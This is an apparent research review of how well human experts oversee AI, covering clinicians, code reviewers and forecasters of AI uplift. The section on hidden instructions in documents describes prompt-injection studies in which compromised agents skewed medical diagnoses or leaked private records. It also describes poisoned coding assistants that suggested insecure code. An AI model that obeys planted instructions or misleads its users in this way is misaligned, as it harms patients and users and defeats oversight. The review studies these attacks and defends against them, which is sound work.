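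These experiments measured what the public thinks, not what doctors do. Sánchez classifies the idea that AI leads doctors to order extra tests for legal protection as an untested hypothesis. But the same review reports that England's health service now faces its first negligence cases in which AI may be a factor. The American Medical Association wants laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. If some US states pass such laws and others don't, researchers could compare how often doctors overrule AI in states with and without them.

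### When physicians disagree about what is wrong

To count missed errors, researchers first have to decide what an error is. If they planted the errors themselves, they already know which outputs are wrong. Otherwise they usually ask an expert, and experts often disagree.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians judge whether an answer meets a written criterion, such as advising emergency care when symptoms require it. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Physicians grading the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Of all verdicts, 77% were "met", so two graders assigning verdicts at random in that proportion would disagree about 35% of the time.

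A rough calculation shows what this implies for a single physician's verdict. Suppose each case has a right answer and two graders each find it with probability *q*, independently of each other. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

disagreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Setting this to 22.5% gives *q* ≈ 87%. A flawless AI grader would appear wrong 13% of the time when measured against one such physician. A majority vote of three such physicians would be right about 95% of the time. The real figures are probably worse, because physicians who make the same mistake agree with each other and so look reliable.

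Few of the disagreements came from some physicians being stricter than others. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing information mattered more:

| Type of question, as classified by physicians | Share of cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

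Physicians were about twice as likely to disagree when the question left out information, but no more likely to disagree when medicine has no clear answer. The missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, but this can't be checked because no physician graded the same case twice.

Experts also disagree when they look for errors themselves. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report, and over 80% of the errors and omissions they flagged were flagged by only one of the three. If all the flags were correct, and the radiologists were equally good and worked independently, each caught fewer than one in five errors. If many of the flags were mistaken, a single radiologist's objections don't reliably identify errors.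 For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed possible omissions from 25 AI-written hospital summaries. On average, at least one of them confirmed 5.64 omissions per summary, but both confirmed only 2.84.

AI graders don't settle the question either. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Pan and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into HealthBench answers, and the verdicts varied depending on which of three leading models graded the answers.

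### Where a missing skill explains more

The case for a missing skill is stronger when the AI's output is a probability. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment combined the AI's evidence with their own incorrectly, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Low effort and poor incentives explain these errors less well than they explain an unedited message.

Medical training may reduce automation bias even when the AI's output is numerical. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases with risk estimates from an AI. Residents with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias that the others had. The sample was small, and the study did not separate what residents had learned about breast imaging from what they had learned about risk.

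Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, proposes testing the hypothesis that a lack of skills such as interpreting validation statistics may explain many failures of medical AI. In one of the paper's examples, hundreds of US hospitals used an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, the alarm missed two thirds of cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sánchez attributes the delay in discovering this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time. Even a doctor with excellent statistical skills would have had the same problem without the hospital's pooled data.

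### Harm in routine practice

Sánchez concludes that existing studies don't establish how often, how badly or for how long reliance on AI harms patients in routine practice. The experiments put errors in four of 18 messages, three of six cases and 12 of 40 mammograms, far more than most AI systems in use would make. Reviewers may be more alert when errors are common, so in a clinic they could catch an even smaller share, although there would also be fewer errors to catch.

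In the largest trial in the review, which covered 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. Later results showed no increase in cancers that surfaced between screenings. The radiologists may have accepted some of the AI's errors, but they still found more cancers with it overall. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

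There is less evidence from practice on AI-written text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and formally evaluated 356 of them. They found omissions in 18% and invented content in 11.5%, and judged that 5.3% contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*. These figures include only the errors the physicians noticed, and the 5.3% refers to potential rather than actual harm to patients.

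## What do experts without security training overlook when someone may be attacking the system?

Most errors in AI-written messages and notes are accidents, but an attacker can choose where a system fails and make the failure hard to see. A good record on ordinary cases is therefore much less reassuring when someone may be attacking the system. Researchers have studied this question best in programmers, because they can plant a security flaw in code and count how many reviewers find it.

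### Accidents and attacks

Suppose an AI sorts incoming laboratory reports and gets 99.9% of a random sample right. It always fails on one unusual type of report, which makes up 0.1% of the total, and never fails on the rest. Its overall failure rate depends on how often each type arrives:

failure rate = Σ (share of reports of type *i*) × (failure rate on type *i*)

For ordinary reports, the failure rate is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.1%. An attacker who has found the weak spot sends only the unusual type, and the AI fails every time. The sample accurately measured performance, but only on the reports that people normally send. Even if just one report in 100 comes from the attacker, the failure rate rises to about 1.1%, and about nine in ten failures are attacks.

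A larger sample helps only if it includes a report that triggers the failure. Suppose one ordinary report in a million does. If a hospital checks 3,000 reports and finds no errors, the rule of three puts the ordinary error rate below 0.1%. But a sample of that size has a 99.7% chance of containing no report that triggers the failure. With 100,000 reports, the chance is still about 90%.

Backups are also less useful against attackers than against random failures. If two systems fail independently, each on 0.1% of cases, both will fail on the same case only once in a million. But an attacker looks for an input that defeats both. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) prepared nine attacks on AI agents, and these worked more than 93% of the time on every model they tested, so a second model that reads the same document could easily be fooled too.

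A doctor who has used an AI on hundreds of patients knows something about its accidental errors but very little about how vulnerable it is to attack. To judge that vulnerability, the doctor would have to ask who could gain from a wrong answer and what that person can change.

### Code reviewers who weren't looking for attacks

Programmers often check each other's changes before they go into a product, a practice called code review. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software practitioners, to review a change to a program for managing staff holidays. The change contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. Both flaws were failures to check a user's input properly. One was SQL injection, a well-known weakness that exposes a database. The other was a less recognisable failure to check a quantity.

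After the first review, the researchers warned participants that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it unprompted | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

Of the 80 reviewers who missed the flaw at first, 20 found it once they knew there was something to find, so they had the knowledge but weren't using it. The other 60 still missed it. Eight people who missed the unchecked quantity mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability.

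About half of the reviewers found the ordinary bug. Those who did were not significantly more likely than the others to find the security flaw, although the estimate is imprecise. This is some evidence that, even for programmers, spotting code that someone could abuse is a different skill from spotting code that doesn't work.

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when code reviewers know from the start that security matters. The study randomly assigned 150 reviewers to four sets of instructions. The code used an outdated method of protecting passwords and contained an error message that revealed sensitive information.

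| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the revealing message | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| Look for security problems, with a general checklist | 35 | 16 | 20 |
| Look for security problems, with a checklist tailored to this code | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Just asking people to look for security problems raised the catch rate for the revealing message from 3% to 46%, and for the outdated method from 21% to 61%. A catch counted only if the reviewer pointed to the flaw itself, so general suspicion would not have been enough. The checklists made no significant further difference.

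Among reviewers without security instructions, those who missed the revealing message most often said they were concentrating on something else. Those who missed the outdated method most often said they lacked knowledge or experience. An instruction to think about security can fix the first problem but not the second. A pharmacologist reading an AI's trial analysis probably has both problems, and works in a field further from security than programming is.

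### Reviewing code that an AI wrote

An early experiment suggested that AI assistance makes people more likely to overlook security flaws. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks and let 33 of them use an AI assistant. On four of the tasks, the people with AI wrote secure code less often. For example, 3% of them wrote a secure program for digitally signing a message, compared with 21% of those without AI. Yet on every task, the people with AI were on average more confident that their code was secure.

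After the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the overall difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) also cites an experiment in which people with AI introduced only 10% more security bugs. Both experiments used early coding models, so their error rates don't apply to current AI, and it is now more useful to ask how people check the AI's output.

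Many experts without security training don't ask the AI for security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them complete coding tasks with AI. None mentioned security in their first prompt, including people who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. Developers who learned their trade before AI tools existed did not reliably do better than those who had always used them.

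In *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), 80 freelance developers wrote code for storing passwords. They did significantly better when told to store the passwords securely, and an added instruction to use AI tools didn't weaken this effect. In a separate study of 21 students, 14 did not trust an AI's security suggestions, but only two checked every piece of AI-written code before using it.

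A rigged assistant more closely resembles an attack. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave some of their 76 freelance developers an assistant that suggested a weak way to store passwords. Of those warned that the AI's recommendation was insecure, 32% still accepted a weak suggestion, often with confidence. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) tested professional developers with tampered coding tools. According to the 2025 paper's summary, those who had the AI generate code used insecure code more often than those with a simpler completion tool or no tool.

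Believing that an AI wrote the code doesn't necessarily make reviewers more thorough. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the code with this label for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no closer inspection. The researchers didn't measure how many faults the practitioners found.

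People may also judge a security fix by qualities that have little to do with security. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. Apart from correctness, participants preferred fixes that came with a clear explanation, kept the program working as before and looked easy to install, all of which an attacker could supply. AI had written every fix, but after each choice the researchers told participants that a human had written one of the two. Most participants ignored this information, though some appeared to switch to the supposedly human fix.

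Some AI-written code may get no human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed code changes at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but cleaner code would also attract fewer comments.

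### Hidden instructions in documents

Doctors, scientists and lawyers are more likely to supervise an agent that reads documents for them than to review code. People outside the expert's control may have written those documents. A doctor's agent might read questionnaires that patients filled in, a scientist's papers from the web, and a lawyer's files from the opposing side.

An AI model takes in the user's request and any accompanying document as text, and it can't always tell the user's instructions from the material it is meant to work on. Someone who controls the document can therefore hide instructions in it that redirect the model. The expert then sees a fluent summary or recommendation, but not why it came out that way. A lawyer probably expects the other side's documents to be misleading, but may not expect them to change how the software behaves.

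Li and colleagues measured how often people notice attacks by having 303 online participants each complete three of nine realistic tasks with an agent that the researchers had compromised. Participants then said whether they had seen anything unusual or questionable, and the researchers counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. When the only warning was a notice at the start, participants noticed 8.6% of the attacks. The true figure may be lower, because some people would probably give the same answers about an honest agent. Participants correctly described what had gone wrong in only 2.7% of cases.

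One task was to produce a medical report, and a tampered questionnaire skewed the diagnosis. Although participants rated this the most dangerous of the nine tasks, they noticed only 7.3% of the attacks.

Technical expertise didn't help either. With only the opening notice, IT professionals noticed 6.8% of attacks and other users noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that expertise can make people more vulnerable, because experts concentrate on the quality of the work and take the process behind it for granted. But the gap between IT professionals and other users is only about 1.2 standard errors, so chance could explain it. People with a master's degree or doctorate noticed 4.6% of attacks, significantly fewer than the 10.7% noticed by people with less education.

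Stronger warnings helped somewhat. Participants noticed 20% of attacks when a reminder appeared next to every answer, and 25% when an alert interrupted their work. However, the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, which makes the comparison less reliable. The software also has to detect suspicious output before it can interrupt anyone, and a real attacker would try to avoid detection. Some participants who missed the attack trusted the agent more because it came with warnings.

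Other studies suggest that people rarely question planted content when it looks like something they see every day. In *The Obvious Invisible Threat* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), 39 people completed tasks on altered web pages, and 97.4% agreed to privacy policies with malicious content. For *SusBench* (2025), researchers added manipulative features to websites, and 25 of 29 participants believed the websites themselves were responsible for them. These people were browsing for themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to supervising an agent.

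There is little direct evidence on professionals outside computing. Only 24 of Li's participants worked in healthcare, but about 100 must have done the medical task, so most of them were not clinicians. Li and colleagues leave open whether their finding about experts applies to medicine or finance. There seem to be no comparable experiments with lawyers or laboratory scientists. The programming studies make it likely that these groups would miss attacks too, but don't show how often.

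### What a security specialist may overlook

Giving the whole job to a security specialist would create the opposite gap, because a specialist can find out that someone changed a file but may not know whether the change matters.

Suppose someone changes four of the 40 outcomes in the migraine trial, so that 14 patients seem to have improved on the drug instead of 12, and five on placebo instead of seven. The difference rises to 45 percentage points. The rough 95% confidence interval, which used to include zero, now runs from 17 to 73 points, so the trial seems to show clearly that the drug works.

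If the file's history lists 300 edits, most of them legitimate corrections, those four could look as routine as a corrected clinic name. A pharmacologist or statistician would know to check the outcomes first. A security specialist may also think a changed storage temperature in a laboratory record is trivial, when it could mean that the samples were useless.

The size of this gap is unknown because researchers have mostly tested whether domain experts notice attacks, not whether security specialists recognise medical or scientific consequences. Still, the gap suggests a way to divide the work. The pharmacologist can list the facts that would change the decision, and the security specialist can then check who could have altered them.

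### Safeguards that don't depend on noticing

Vigilance is a weak defence even among people who have it. Across all the warning conditions, Li's participants noticed 14.1% of attacks, and those who relied on their own judgment to question the agent noticed 19.6%. Limiting what a deceived agent can do is safer.

Suppose attackers hide instructions in 100 documents to make a doctor's agent send patient records to an outsider, and the agent obeys in 93 cases. If doctors notice as often as Li's participants did, and stop every attack they notice, the results would be:

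| Safeguard | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Notice at the start (8.6% noticed) | 85 |
| Interrupting alert (25% noticed) | 70 |
| Agent has no way to send records outside the hospital | 0 |

The measure in the last row works only if the software enforces the limit, but it doesn't depend on the doctor noticing anything. Permissions can be kept narrow throughout for the same reason. An agent that only has to summarise a trial can be allowed to read that trial's files but not to edit them or send email.

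Restricting an agent's permissions can't prevent every kind of harm. In two of Li's nine tasks, the agent leaked private information, which tighter permissions might have stopped. In most of the others, it gave distorted advice, such as a skewed diagnosis or a manipulated ranking of job candidates. An agent needs no special permissions to do this, because giving advice is its job. To guard against it, someone has to check important facts against an original record that neither the agent nor an outsider can change.

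Limits also make agents less useful. Chen and colleagues found that the most cautious of the six web agents they tested resisted more attacks but often failed to finish its tasks. Asking for human approval before each risky step is a compromise, but it again depends on people staying vigilant, and they may not want many interruptions. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a system for supervising coding agents, 10 of 21 experienced users worried about security vulnerabilities, and 11 preferred the agent to check in only at key milestones.

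Someone also has to choose the agent's permissions before it starts work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers begin overseeing agents while configuring them and planning the task. Some developers in Bappy and colleagues' study chose to restrict their agents' permissions without formal guidance from their employers. A doctor is less likely to know that such settings exist, so the hospital should set safe limits by default.

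A separate security review can cover the gaps that permissions leave, but only if someone carries it out. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, one reviewer missed the outdated password method partly because they assumed someone else would assess security. A pharmacologist could easily assume the same of the hospital's IT department, while the IT department assumes the pharmacologist has checked the data.

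One security reviewer may not be enough. Programmers who were looking for security problems still missed the revealing error message 54% of the time. If their misses were independent, two such reviewers would catch about 71% of similar flaws, and three about 84%. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Trained security specialists should do better than these programmers, but they would still need the pharmacologist to tell them which numbers in the trial matter.

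## How well do domain experts forecast what AI will do?

An expert may know that someone could misuse an AI without knowing how likely anyone is to succeed. Suppose a virologist reviews a new AI's answers about growing viruses and finds them all correct. Whether the company should release the AI also depends on how many people would try to follow the answers, how many would manage it in a real laboratory, and how many could have done it with a search engine. The difference between the last two numbers reflects the AI's *uplift*, which is how much better people can do a task with it than with other public tools.

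Test scores don't provide these forecasts, which are about people. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, noted that people disagreed widely about what measurements of AI's research ability implied for the world. It therefore helped run a pilot survey in which eight AI experts and ten superforecasters predicted what would follow in several hypothetical scenarios.

### Keeping score

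The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% can score in two ways:

- The event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- The event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

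Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Exaggeration doesn't pay. If events of some kind happen at a rate *r* and a forecaster gives each of them the probability *p*, the average score is

*r*(1 − *r*) + (*p* − *r*)²

The first part is due to chance, which nobody can avoid. The second part is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *p* equals *r*.

Experts' forecasts were rarely scored before Philip Tetlock began collecting them. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Over about two decades, he gathered forecasts from 284 political experts, who did no better than newspaper readers at long-range forecasting. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subject than experts from other fields.

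In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence agency funded from 2011, a small share of the volunteers were accurate year after year. Researchers call these generalists *superforecasters*. Most had no special knowledge of the countries or conflicts in the questions.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

A trial in Massachusetts made it possible to compare superforecasters with virologists on a question about AI. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), involved 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The organiser, a nonprofit called Active Site, provided a laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions.

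Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to the internet and to language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Five of the 76 participants with only the internet succeeded (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

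During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, began preparing a survey about the trial's outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the predictions that 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists made before the results were known.

| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI added |
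|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median biosecurity expert | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption the trial's designers used | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts. Giving every participant with AI a 40% chance of success, as the median virologist did, would have earned a Brier score of 0.17, where lower is better. The superforecasters' 16% would have scored 0.06, close to the 0.05 for forecasting the actual success rate.

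Chance in the trial can't explain the virologists' error. With so few successes, the true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 14% without AI and from 2% to 13% with it, and the virologists' forecasts were far above both ranges. The superforecasters' forecast of 8% without AI was within the range, and their forecast of 16% with AI was slightly above it.

It is less certain that virologists in general would do worse than superforecasters. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found no statistically significant differences (p = 0.065 for the novices with AI and p = 0.179 for those without). The evidence for a difference between superforecasters and all the domain experts together was weaker still (p = 0.239 and p = 0.727). These tests compare averages, which a few extreme forecasts can shift a lot.

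Parry and colleagues also used a *bootstrap*, redrawing the groups of forecasters at random many times and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the redraws, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. The researchers consider this order robust, but it may have changed in almost a quarter of the redraws.

Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 people by their forecasts on 12 questions with known outcomes. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If profession made no difference, the chance of finding no virologist in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. However, the researchers chose the cut-off of 15 somewhat arbitrarily, and they warn against drawing definitive conclusions from a single, somewhat noisy result. Someone who was simply pessimistic about beginners would have done well on this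 trial without being a good forecaster in general.

### Did the virologists misjudge the AI or the novices?

The virologists' forecasts were too high mainly because they overestimated how often novices would succeed without AI. They expected AI to help proportionally less than the superforecasters did. Their medians imply that AI would raise novices' success rate from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

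We can't tell from the trial which group was closer on that ratio. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The superforecasters' advantage is therefore unproven for uplift, which is what a release decision mostly depends on.

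One possible reason virologists overrate beginners is that they have forgotten how many small things they had to learn before their own experiments worked. Hong and colleagues report that the procedures proved much harder for novices than pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. But the experts didn't always err in that direction. More than half of the novices managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. People who train students see selected beginners working with a teacher, so even long teaching experience gives them little feedback on what unsupervised beginners can do.

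### A test that AI passed years early

On a different question, experts expected too little from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They predicted when an AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill at fixing problems in virology experiments. Most participants expected this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

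According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the superforecasters also wrongly thought that AI would need until 2030 to reach such capabilities. The domain experts had relevant knowledge, since 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the question was really about the speed of AI progress, which is neither group's speciality.

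Experts in one study expected too little of AI on a virology test, while experts in the other expected too much of novices who used AI in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because the test measures whether the AI answers correctly, while the trial measures what novices can do with its help. A novice has to ask the right question, recognise a wrong answer and then do the laboratory work. Suppose the share of an AI's advice that is correct rises from 40% to 80%, but only one in ten novices can carry out correct advice. The test score rises by 40 percentage points, but the novices' success rate rises only from 4% to 8%.

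Several details of the Active Site trial fit this explanation. The AI often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, so the participants who used it requested materials sooner than the others but got them right about as often. Participants who used the AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% never uploaded a picture for it to examine. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show how to handle cells. The participants were novices, so they were overseeing the AI without the domain knowledge to do it. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more out of the same models because they can tell which suggestions are wrong.

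The trial's low success rates are weak evidence about today's AI, which is much stronger than the models of mid-2025. Even then, Hong and colleagues cautioned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. After learning the result, forecasters in the follow-up survey predicted a median success rate of 7% for people with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters who have just seen a surprisingly low result may rely on it too heavily, especially when AI is improving so quickly.

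### Where AI experts beat superforecasters

Superforecasters have done worse than domain experts at predicting AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that have since resolved. Four of these questions were about AI's results on tests, and the table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

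| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each row is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' probabilities have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts' have a score of 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but that comparison is a little unfair because the rows include only events that happened.

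The experts' lead on AI may come partly from a general tendency to expect fast progress in their own field. In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. The median domain expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate.

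More recent results also favour AI experts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd judged that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. For instance, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

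Todd also scored personal forecasts made on the institute's AI panel. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most panellists had forecast a lower score, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The review is informal and covers forecasts that Todd selected, so it measures the gap between groups less precisely than the tournament does.

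AI experts' forecasts can still be off by decades. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Todd blames his low forecasts partly on treating exponential growth as linear, a mistake that has little to do with AI. If a test score doubles from 2% to 4% in one period, someone who expects two more points in each period will predict 10% after four periods. If the score keeps doubling, it will be 32% by then. The growth has to slow as the score approaches 100%, but much of the rise comes late and looks sudden. A forecaster who knows how the AI works can still wrongly expect linear growth. In the 2022 tournament, extending the current trend gave more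 accurate forecasts than the individual forecasters did, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

Superforecasters may already have adjusted for their past bias. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists predicted when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster answered 2028, while the median AI expert answered 2030. A group's past bias therefore does not reliably predict which way it will err next.

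### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers who use AI every day might forecast its effects better, since they are forecasting their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 experienced developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each task.

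The table converts the results into the time needed for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Forecast of 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast of 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down, but after months of using it they still believed it had sped them up. The machine learning experts, who knew the most about AI, made less accurate forecasts than the developers. Although the developers misjudged AI's effect, they were good at predicting which tasks would take longer. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

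Experience may not have corrected the developers because each does a task only once. A developer who finishes a repair in two hours with AI never learns how long it would have taken without it. The same is true of a radiologist who reads a scan with AI or a doctor who edits an AI's draft. Only a comparison like this trial can show what would have happened without AI, and few workplaces run one.

The slowdown finding is out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which recruited a larger group from August 2025. METR (2026), which ran both trials, estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers who returned from the first study (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

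Even these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks with the most to gain. A newer design avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That pilot compared two AIs rather than work with and without AI.

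Developers may be right today that AI speeds them up, but they may not know by how much. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR employees reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. If so, learning how far people had misjudged the AI made them more cautious, although their estimates could also be too low.

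### Matching the forecaster to the question

A forecasting record helps most when similar events provide a base rate. Few people had seen novices attempt virology with AI, but beginners often fail at long, complicated tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. A superforecaster can use both facts without knowing how to grow cells. A virologist's detailed knowledge of the procedure can make these facts easier to forget.

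Domain knowledge should help more when a change in the field has made the past a poor guide. In early 2025, AI progress had recently sped up, and it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible given the uncertainty, but the forecasts turned out to be much too slow. An AI researcher who understood what had caused the change had a reason to expect faster progress. Domain experts can also judge how individual cases compare, as the developers did with their tasks.

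A single question about releasing a new AI therefore needs several forecasters. A virologist can identify the steps where beginners are likely to get stuck and check whether the AI's advice would get them through. A superforecaster can then estimate how many beginners would finish, and an AI researcher can estimate how soon a better model might change the answer. Participants in a 2026 workshop suggested that forecasting experts could partly replace domain experts in turning evidence about AI risk into probabilities (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Red-team judges also make such forecasts when they estimate the chance of misuse.

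Neither a good forecasting record nor domain knowledge has been shown to help with the final step, predicting how much harm will follow from what AI can do. This is a conditional forecast, which estimates how one event would change the chance of another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) contrasts conditional questions with the ordinary ones on which forecasters earn their records. AI systems have done well on ordinary questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best of them about level with superforecasters, but Alexander considers their skill at conditional questions still untested.

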